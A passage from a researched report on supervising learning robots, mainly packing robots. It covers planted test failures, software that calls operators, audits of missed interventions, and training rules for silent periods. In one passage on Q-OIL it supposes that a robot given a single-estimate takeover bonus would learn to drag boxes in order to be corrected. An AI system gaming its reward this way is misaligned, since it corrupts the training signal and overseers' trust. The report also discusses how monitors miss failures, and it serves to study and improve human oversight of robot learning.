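For a remote supervisor, the closest equivalent to a planted X-ray image is a recorded failure. The software replaces the live camera feed with video of the robot dropping a bottle, then tells her it was a test. While the video plays, the robot must stand still because nobody is watching it, and her commands must not reach it. The video must also match the current box, goods and lighting, or she will learn to recognise tests instead of failures.

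A supervisor beside the robot sees the machine itself, so planting a failure means making the robot fail. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) staged failures to test software that calls an operator. They moved a box five centimetres so that the robot's grasp missed, and in another test they lowered an object while keeping it similar in the camera image. Engineers could do the same with unbreakable goods, or program the robot to make mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of corrections. Nobody seems to have planted failures to test the supervisors of a robot that was learning on the job.

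A staged failure can break things or hurt someone nearby, so the engineers need a way to stop it if the supervisor does not. It can also contaminate the training data, because if she misses a planted drop and the learning method treats silence as approval, the drop is falsely labeled as approved. The engineers therefore have to mark every planted failure in the log and remove the robot's actions during it from the training data. Her correction of a physically staged failure is real, so they can keep it, but they have to delete her response to a recording because her movements had no effect on the robot.

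Tests may also slow the supervisor's reaction to real failures if she suspects that a falling bottle is only a test. A one-second delay matters more with a falling bottle than with a suitcase on a screen. She may also concentrate on the kinds of failure that the engineers plant, which may be out of date after the robot is updated.

### Letting the robot call for help

ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, calls the supervisor when the situation looks too unfamiliar or too risky. Its novelty score is the variance of the actions that several copies of the policy propose, averaged over the parts of the action, such as movement in each direction. Its risk score is 1 minus the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counted for less.

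If the supervisor is willing to help on 1% of steps, each threshold is the score that only 1% of the robot's earlier steps exceeded. The thresholds therefore depend on her availability, not on how often the robot fails. She can stop helping when her actions and the robot's are similar and the risk is below its median.

Both scores seem necessary. In a simulated ring-threading task, ThriftyDAgger's trained policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 49 when the researchers removed either score and 57 with HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger switched to human control less often per run than HG-DAgger (0.9 times against 1.5), but each intervention lasted longer, so the person performed about twice as many actions (44 against 20).

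The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism uses the supervisor's takeovers to learn when to call them. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), an expert watches the first one or two runs. The system then learns a score that is close to −1 for the expert's actions and close to +1 for robot actions that differ clearly from them. A high score triggers a call. Training also spreads high scores back to the steps that lead up to a disagreement, so the call can come early. As the policy comes to match the expert, the scores fall and the calls become rarer.

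Cai and colleagues compared methods in a driving simulator, giving each 2,000 steps of expert time. They counted every step the expert had to watch under human gating, which makes this comparison fairer than most. However, the expert was a neural network that could not get bored, and they assumed it always behaved correctly.

Five times a second, AutoIntervene searches a memory of successful work for moments that resemble the current camera images, then checks whether the robot's planned movement resembles what happened next in those moments. If either match is poor twice in a row, it hands control to the operator, and it takes control back when the robot's plans fit the memory again. Tang and Zhi set the thresholds so that each check would reject about 5% of moments in good demonstrations.

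With AutoIntervene, operators controlled a two-armed robot for about a third less time across seven tasks than when they decided for themselves when to intervene. Tang and Zhi suggest that people hold on to the controls after the robot has recovered, which fills the training data with easy work. However, packing a towel into a box took more operator control with AutoIntervene (112 seconds) than without it (83 seconds).

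*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses other software to make most corrections. One helper steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and another runs scripted moves such as reopening the gripper and trying again. A scheduler learns by trial and error whether to use a helper or leave the policy in control. It also regularly makes the policy work unassisted, since constant help would hide whether the policy still needs it.

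The table compares each system with the human-gated method its designers tested. Each group measured effort differently, so the rows are not comparable.

| System | Human effort | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger, three simulated robots | 7.9 interventions instead of 10.6 | 9.2 tasks completed instead of 5.1 |
| Adaptive Intervention Mechanism, simulated driving | 2,000 expert steps for each method | 82% instead of 61% |
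| AutoIntervene, seven real tasks | 123 seconds of control per task instead of 180 | 80% instead of 69% |
| UniIntervene++, five real tasks | control of 0.77% of steps instead of 54% | 90% instead of 84% |

The last row is the most striking, but software was correcting the robot for most of the remaining time that it needed help, and 56% of steps were assisted in some way. A person also stayed ready to take over if the robot did something unsafe. In a 100-minute training run, 0.77% is 46 seconds, so an operator who has to watch the rest of the run watches for 99 minutes and acts for less than one. That is much closer to Mackworth's clock than the older method was, since an operator who controls the arm half of the time has little chance to drift off. Software that reduces interventions without reducing watching may therefore make lapses more likely.

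### Failures that trigger no call

A supervisor who relies on the software's calls will miss whatever the software misses. Suppose the packing robot fails 50 times and the supervisor would catch 60% of the failures on her own. Suppose she also deals with every call, and the software's misses are unrelated to hers.

| Share of failures the software detects | Caught if she also keeps watching | Caught if she only answers calls |
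|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 40% | 38 | 20 |
| 80% | 46 | 40 |

If she stops watching, she still catches more failures with the better software than she would alone, but fewer with the worse software. The middle column is also optimistic, because some failures are hard for both her and the software to spot. When the robot smoothly drags a box across a glass, all the copies of its policy may agree on the movement, so ThriftyDAgger's novelty score stays low. If the goal is a closed carton, the risk score stays low too.

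Some detectors are as poor as the worse one in the table. In Tang and Zhi's test with the shifted box, two versions of one older method caught 80% of the failures and another caught 40%, and all of them interrupted at least eight of ten normal runs. A supervisor who gets so many false alarms will presumably start to dismiss them. AutoIntervene caught all ten failures and raised no false alarms, but with only ten failures tested, its true detection rate could still be about 70%.

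Nobody appears to have measured how many failures people overlook once they rely on a learning robot to call them. In an experiment by Foroughi and colleagues, people overlooked the automation's misses far more often than its false alarms, which is discouraging. Cai and colleagues themselves warn developers about overdependence on automation.

Detectors that learn from takeovers have a further weakness, which is that they also learn from the supervisor's misses. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) extended Sirius with a monitor that predicts where the robot will be ten steps later. It calls a person if the predicted situation is unfamiliar or resembles the moments before past takeovers. One person per task watched the whole first round to supply those takeovers, and in later rounds watched only when called. The monitor uses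 the robot's ordinary steps as examples of normal work, and these can include failures the supervisor missed.

Suppose that in the first round the supervisor catches nine out of ten fumbled grasps but only four out of ten drags. A monitor that learned these rates exactly would put the chance of failure at 90% for a fumble and 40% for a drag. With the 60% threshold that Liu and colleagues used, it would alert her to every fumble but never to a drag. Because she no longer watches everything, she would miss all ten of the next round's drags, and they would become examples of normal work. Liu and colleagues rebalance the examples in training, which would move the cut-off, but a failure that she rarely catches would still be the first that the monitor stops flagging.

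Liu and colleagues' accuracy test could hide this problem, because it measured how far the monitor's warnings overlapped with the takeovers of a person who watched the whole time. A monitor that correctly flagged a drag the person had overlooked would get a lower score. The overlap was 21% to 32%, better than the 4% to 20% of earlier detectors. Liu and colleagues also found that ThriftyDAgger's estimate of success tends to rise as a task progresses, so it misses failures near the end, which in packing is when the robot closes the carton.

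A warehouse could combine the two approaches. The supervisor would answer calls for most of the shift and watch everything for half an hour twice a day, with planted failures to measure her hit rate. These sessions would be short enough for her to stay fairly alert, and her takeovers would show the engineers what the software misses. But if the robot has five real failures in an eight-hour shift, fewer than one on average would occur during the two sessions, so a rare kind of failure could go unnoticed for weeks.

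## How can missed interventions be found and kept out of training?

Breaks and alerts will not prevent every missed intervention, so engineers also need to look for misses in the recordings before they retrain. Planting failures lets them measure how often supervisors catch a problem, but only for the kinds of failure they thought to plant. To find the real misses, someone has to review the stretches without interventions.

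### A second look at the recordings

Suppose another person reviews the recording of a shift without knowing where the live supervisor took over. The live supervisor intervened on 30 failures, the reviewer marks 40, and 24 failures appear on both lists. The reviewer's list works as a test of the live supervisor, who caught 24 of its 40 failures, so her hit rate is 60%. If her 30 failures are 60% of the total, the total is 50:

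total failures = (found live × found in review) / found by both = 30 × 40 / 24 = 50.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The two people found 46 failures between them, so the calculation implies four more that neither noticed. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 failures on the reviewer's list, the live supervisor's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

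The calculation assumes that the failures one person misses are no harder than average for the other to spot. Suppose both people missed another 30 failures because they happened behind the robot's arm, where no camera could see them. The estimated hit rate would still be 60%, but the supervisor would have caught only 30 of 80 failures, or 38%.

The same error appears in a milder form when some failures are just harder for both people to see. In this invented example, within each kind of failure, one person's misses don't depend on the other's.

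| | True failures | Found live | Found in review | Found by both | Estimated live hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fumbled grasps | 50 | 40 | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Smooth drags | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Both kinds pooled | 100 | 50 | 65 | 40 | 62% |

The supervisor caught half of the failures, but the estimate from the pooled lists is 62%. Engineers can correct this by doing the calculation separately for each kind of failure and adding the totals. That doesn't help with failures that neither person can see, which are found only when someone opens the carton.

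The recording can also bias the reviewer. The arm suddenly moves differently when the live supervisor takes over, and a reviewer who notices this will mark nearly every failure the supervisor caught, which makes the hit rate look too high. Cutting each clip at the takeover makes the hit rate look too low, because the reviewer sees only the beginning of a caught failure but sees a missed one through to its outcome.

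Reviewing the full recording of a shift takes roughly as long as the shift. The reviewer's attention can also lapse, but unlike the live supervisor, she can pause and replay the recording.

### Auditing random segments

An audit takes less time. The auditor closely examines a random sample of the silent segments, along with the video before and after each one. In the earlier example, 1,000 segments contain 50 failures and the hit rate is 60%, so 20 of the 970 silent segments contain a missed failure. If the auditor examines 300 silent segments and finds six failures, contamination is about 2%. That implies about 19 missed failures across all 970, which together with the 30 takeovers gives an estimated hit rate of 61%.

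With only six, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 81%. Audits are better at showing that contamination is low. If the auditor finds no failures in 300 segments, the engineers can be 95% confident that contamination is below about 1%.

An audit works whether or not two people's misses are related, provided the auditor recognises every failure she examines. It measures contamination but removes little of it, since checking 300 of 970 segments should remove only about six of the 20 wrong labels. Engineers could remove more by auditing the most suspect segments, such as those with glass or those late in the shift, but they would then have to correct for the uneven sampling to avoid overestimating how often the supervisor misses failures.

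### Records of attention

A record of when the supervisor was watching could show which periods without intervention are suspect, without anyone reviewing them. A camera can catch obvious inattention, as the one in the Tempe car did. Ficarella and colleagues looked for subtler signs in the eyes of volunteers supervising a simulated autopilot. After long waits, the volunteers moved their eyes less often and looked longer at each point, which the researchers interpret as disengagement. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, which suggests reduced vigilance. Their eyes also seemed to narrow, but this result became uncertain when the researchers allowed people to differ in how they changed over time.

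A warehouse could use the distinction to decide whether a supervisor needs a rest or has too little to do, but it would be much less useful for telling whether she was paying attention at a particular moment. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the preceding few seconds of eye data whether a volunteer would respond slowly or quickly. Its best accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. It didn't predict misses, because the researchers excluded the roughly 10% of cases in which the volunteer didn't respond. More blinking didn't go with slower responses either, as the volunteers responded as quickly or slightly faster as the session went on.

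### Leaving silence out

The simplest training rule is to drop every segment in which the supervisor did not intervene, as HG-DAgger does. This keeps missed errors from being treated as approved behavior, but it discards a lot of data. In the recordings by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people controlled about 40,000 of 200,000 steps, so the rule would drop about four-fifths of them.

A less drastic rule keeps a segment without an intervention only if a record confirms that the supervisor was paying attention. Suppose she attends to two-thirds of the 1,000 segments, catches 90% of the failures in them and misses all the failures in the rest. Her overall hit rate is 60%, as before. Contamination is 2.1% if the engineers keep every segment without an intervention, but 0.5% if they keep only those she attended to, which means discarding a third of the 1,000 segments.

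These figures assume a perfect record. A detector that was right 56% of the time would discard nearly half of the silent segments and lower contamination only to 1.8%. Even a perfect record would leave in the training data the failures that she saw but did not correct, just as drivers on the test track watched obstacles until they hit them.

A robot could also use its supervisor's attention to decide what to try. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) had a robot learn to push a cup to a marked spot at the edge of a table while a person pressed buttons for good and bad moves. When the person was watching, about half of the robot's moves were actions she had not yet seen. When she looked away, it kept to actions she had already approved. In a simulation with two short periods of attention, the robot earned 44% more reward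 than it did with the same learning method without using attention.

With ten real people the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also fixed the periods of attention in advance, so the robot never had to detect them. Still, the idea would suit a packing robot, which could save unfamiliar movements for when its supervisor is clearly watching. This approach would discard no data, but the robot would learn little new while she looked away.

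### Treating silence as unlabelled

Engineers can also keep what the robot saw while its supervisor was silent without treating its actions as correct. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) treats these periods as unlabelled data and uses later versions of the policy to supply the missing human actions. If the packing robot dragged a box across a glass on Monday and had learned to lift boxes by Thursday, Thursday's policy could label Monday's images with a lift. This takes computing time but no extra human work. However, if nobody ever corrected a drag, the later policy will probably drag the box too, and the new label will repeat the mistake.

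Treating all silence as unlabelled also discards some approval. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, asked 26 people to judge moves in Pac-Man by pressing one button for good and another for bad. The participants stayed silent on 30% of the moves. A program that learned from their feedback did better when it counted silence as approval, even when the researchers had told participants that silence meant the move could have been better.

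Part of the advantage came from the recordings, which showed fairly good play. When the researchers ignored the teachers and marked every move as good, the program did better than when they marked every move as bad. The teachers also had an easier job than a robot's supervisor, because the game paused after each move to give them time to respond and each video lasted only five minutes. The experiment therefore supports treating silence as approval when the robot is competent and the person is certainly watching, but gives little support for doing so otherwise.

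The program scored lower when people were told that their silence would be taken to mean no mistake than when they got open-ended instructions. Its average score was 447 instead of 462 on one game board and 371 instead of 413 on the other. So an employer can't assume that warning supervisors that the robot learns from their silence will improve the data.

People also differ in what they mean by silence. Some trainers stay silent when an action is right, and others when it is wrong. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* describes two algorithms that learn much faster by taking each trainer's strategy into account. This works when the silence is intentional, but not when it comes from a lapse in attention.

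### Judging by the outcome

Another rule is to judge each run by whether the task succeeded and disregard the supervisor's silence. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *Rollout then Recycle*, recorded seven policies on 12 tabletop tasks, and an operator labelled each of the 3,118 runs as successful, suboptimal or failed. Gao and colleagues note that learning from outcomes is an option when expert actions are hard to obtain but outcomes are easy to verify. Packed cartons are harder to verify because a person would have to open each one to see its contents. At 20 seconds each, checking 1,000 cartons would take more than five hours.

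A single verdict on a whole run also does not show where the mistake was. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) make this point in *ValueFormer* about a robot that builds sandwiches from six ingredients in about a minute. If training scores every moment of a failed run as zero, the robot learns to associate the good work at the start with failure.

Instead, they have a person mark the stage at which the run went wrong. The score rises until then, as in a successful run, and decays afterwards. A run that fails at the lettuce, the fifth ingredient, reaches 0.64, while one that fails at the patty, the second, reaches only 0.33. For the packing robot, the careful grasps before a drag would still get credit. The method needs only one mark per failed run, but someone must first notice that the run failed. Sa and colleagues tried to automate the marking with an AI model, but its estimates were off by an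 average of 21% of the run's length, twice the error they considered usable.

### Shifting and trimming the labels around a takeover

Takeovers also label moments when something was wrong, but the labels come late. Sa and colleagues therefore start the "mistake" label 1.5 seconds before each takeover. They exclude the 3.5 seconds before that from their mistake detector's training data because it is unclear whether the robot had already gone wrong. This discards at most about 19 minutes across their 333 takeovers and requires no extra human work.

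Adding these labels to a smaller set of hand-made ones raised the share of mistakes the detector flagged before the operator reacted from 35% to 95%, with the same rate of false alarms. But the researchers defined a mistake as a moment when the operator intervened. Failures that the operator missed counted as good work in both training and testing, so the test can't show whether the detector finds them.

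If the supervisor catches most fumbled grasps, a detector trained on the ones she caught might recognise some of those she missed, and engineers could then exclude them from training. Sa and colleagues tried something similar by giving zero weight to robot steps that their detector judged to be failing. The retrained robot completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 when training did not use the detector. This difference could easily be chance, as they acknowledge. They also applied the zero weight only in runs that contained a takeover, so a run in which the operator missed everything kept its full weight.

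The detector would be worse at finding drags, which the supervisor seldom catches. Zhai and colleagues' takeover predictor has the same weakness, because its examples of "no takeover needed" come from ordinary robot work.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, exclude everything the robot did in the segment before a takeover from the actions the new policy copies, so they don't have to estimate when the mistake began. They still use the end of the segment, where the operator took over, to teach the policy a failure signal, an extra output that should rise when something is going wrong. They use only the end because nobody knows when the failure started. The examples of successful work come from people operating the robot, so a lack of intervention is never treated as approval. Producing those demonstrations is the largest part of the human work.

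The resulting policy scored higher than one without the signals on all five real tasks. The gains ranged from 2.6 points out of 10 (5.7 to 8.3) for putting a flower in a vase to a negligible 0.2 points (8.4 to 8.6) for a capsule-toy machine. Neither policy learned to copy the robot's actions from before takeovers, so the comparison shows the value of the signals, not of excluding those actions.

### Learning from late takeovers

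A fixed shift of 1.5 seconds suits a supervisor whose delay is always about the same, but trust and distraction make delays vary. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* proposes a method for this, called Learning from Delayed Interventions. It assumes that the supervisor keeps a rough running total of how badly the robot has behaved recently. She takes over when

total cost of the last *w* steps > *α*,

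where *α* is her tolerance. An attentive supervisor has a low tolerance and reacts to small errors. As she comes to trust the robot, or becomes distracted, her tolerance rises and she reacts only to serious ones. The researchers, who raised the target tolerance as the policy improved, also asked the supervisor after each takeover how late she had actually been, on a four-level scale.

| Level | State of the car at the takeover |
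|---|---|
| 1 | a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | a serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | a critical state that only immediate action can save |
| 4 | already crashed, or past saving |

The method learns the cost of the robot's actions by comparing pairs of segments, one that led to a takeover and one that did not. It ranks the takeover segment as worse only if the supervisor's tolerance was at least as high in that segment as in the other. For example, if she took over at tolerance level 3 and let the robot continue at level 2, the takeover segment must have been worse. If the levels were reversed, the other segment might have been just as bad, so the method does not rank the pair.

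Suppose a packing robot's supervisor stops a drag at the first touch on Monday, when her tolerance is at level 1. By Friday her tolerance is at level 3, and she lets several drags pass. A method that treats silence as approval would count Friday's silence as evidence against Monday's correction. Learning from Delayed Interventions does not compare the two, so Friday's silence does not weaken the correction.

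For each permitted pair, training adjusts the costs to make the correct ranking more likely, using

chance that segment A is worse than segment B = e^(cost of A) / (e^(cost of A) + e^(cost of B)).

If the learned costs are 4 and 2, for instance, the chance is 88%. Comparisons alone don't constrain the costs enough, so the researchers also add random errors to the supervisor's own actions and train the cost to match the size of each error. Without this step, 99% of test drives on the simulated highway ended early. Finally, the policy learns to copy the supervisor's actions where she was in control and to choose low-cost actions everywhere, including stretches where she didn't intervene.

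The researchers tested the method on the same three simulated roads as HG-DAgger and EIL. The table shows the share of test drives that ended early, alongside the lowest share among the four other methods they tried.

| Simulated road | Learning from Delayed Interventions | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 83% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 30% |
| Left turn at an intersection | 40% | 44% |

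The highway result is impressive, and the car also travelled nearly twice as far as with the next-best method. The difference at the intersection is within the normal variation between runs. In a fourth test, which used a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated expert, the method did only slightly better than the next-best one. The method may have helped most on the highway because the supervisors intervened most often there, which gave it more late takeovers to learn from.

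The method does not discard any period without a takeover outright, but it needs a report for every takeover. At five seconds each, the roughly 2,200 reports from the highway would take about three hours. The method also depends on accurate reports. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' reports with the target tolerance they had set in advance, the share of highway drives that ended early rose from 34% to 58%, still lower than with the other methods.

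The researchers argue that people generally know in hindsight how late they were, which is plausible when the car has just hit something. But the programmers who overlooked silent defects were mostly confident in their work, and a packing supervisor who was looking elsewhere may not know when a drag began. Engineers could check her reports of how late she was against her reaction times to planted failures.

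A missed intervention is harder to handle than a late one, because there is no takeover to report on. If the supervisor's tolerance is recorded as level 1 and her attention lapses for ten seconds, the method will treat a drag in that time as better than anything she stopped. In the driving simulator, a crash ended the run, so even a failure that nobody reacted to was recorded, but a glass that cracks in a closed carton doesn't stop the robot, so that failure may go unrecorded.

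### Rewarding takeovers without approving silence

Q-OIL, by Teegavarapu and colleagues, uses takeovers as hints about what to try rather than as perfect examples to copy. A step without a takeover earns only the task reward, typically 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, while each step under the person's control also earns a small bonus.

Q-OIL keeps two running estimates of how good each action is. One is the task estimate, which counts only the task reward. The other guides the policy, and training moves it towards

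task reward + bonus + *γ* × (task estimate for the next situation),

where *γ* is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus appears only in the step that earned it, because the last term leaves it out.

With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the value of the robot's mistakes that lead to a takeover. Suppose the packing supervisor takes over for 30 steps after the robot drags a box, each step earns a bonus of 0.1, and the discount is 0.99. The bonuses would add about 2.6 to the value of the robot's last step before the takeover, more than the reward of 1 for finishing the task, so the robot would learn to drag boxes in order to be corrected. With two estimates, the bonuses add nothing to that step's value. In the researchers' simulations, performance with a single estimate got worse as they raised the bonus, while Q-OIL worked about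 equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

The policy also copies the person's actions, but with a low weight of about 0.1. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer, because it makes up less of the training data.

Four people supervised Q-OIL and other methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL succeeded more often with fewer interventions. The researchers then compared it with a similar method that had no bonus, using a real two-armed robot on two tasks. Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 trials, against none for the other method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of 10 trials, against 30%. With Q-OIL, the person was in control for 18% of the training steps on the bottle task, against 25% with the other method, and for 11% on the coffee task, against 24%. Because success rose as takeovers fell, the drop in takeovers probably reflects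 a better robot and not only a less attentive supervisor.

None of these experiments counted missed interventions. The method keeps all the data recorded when the supervisor did not intervene, but it needs a reliable signal of success, and someone had to reset the objects after every run. The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise when the robot had dropped a pen into a bowl. A packing robot would need a classifier that can detect a cracked glass inside a closed carton.
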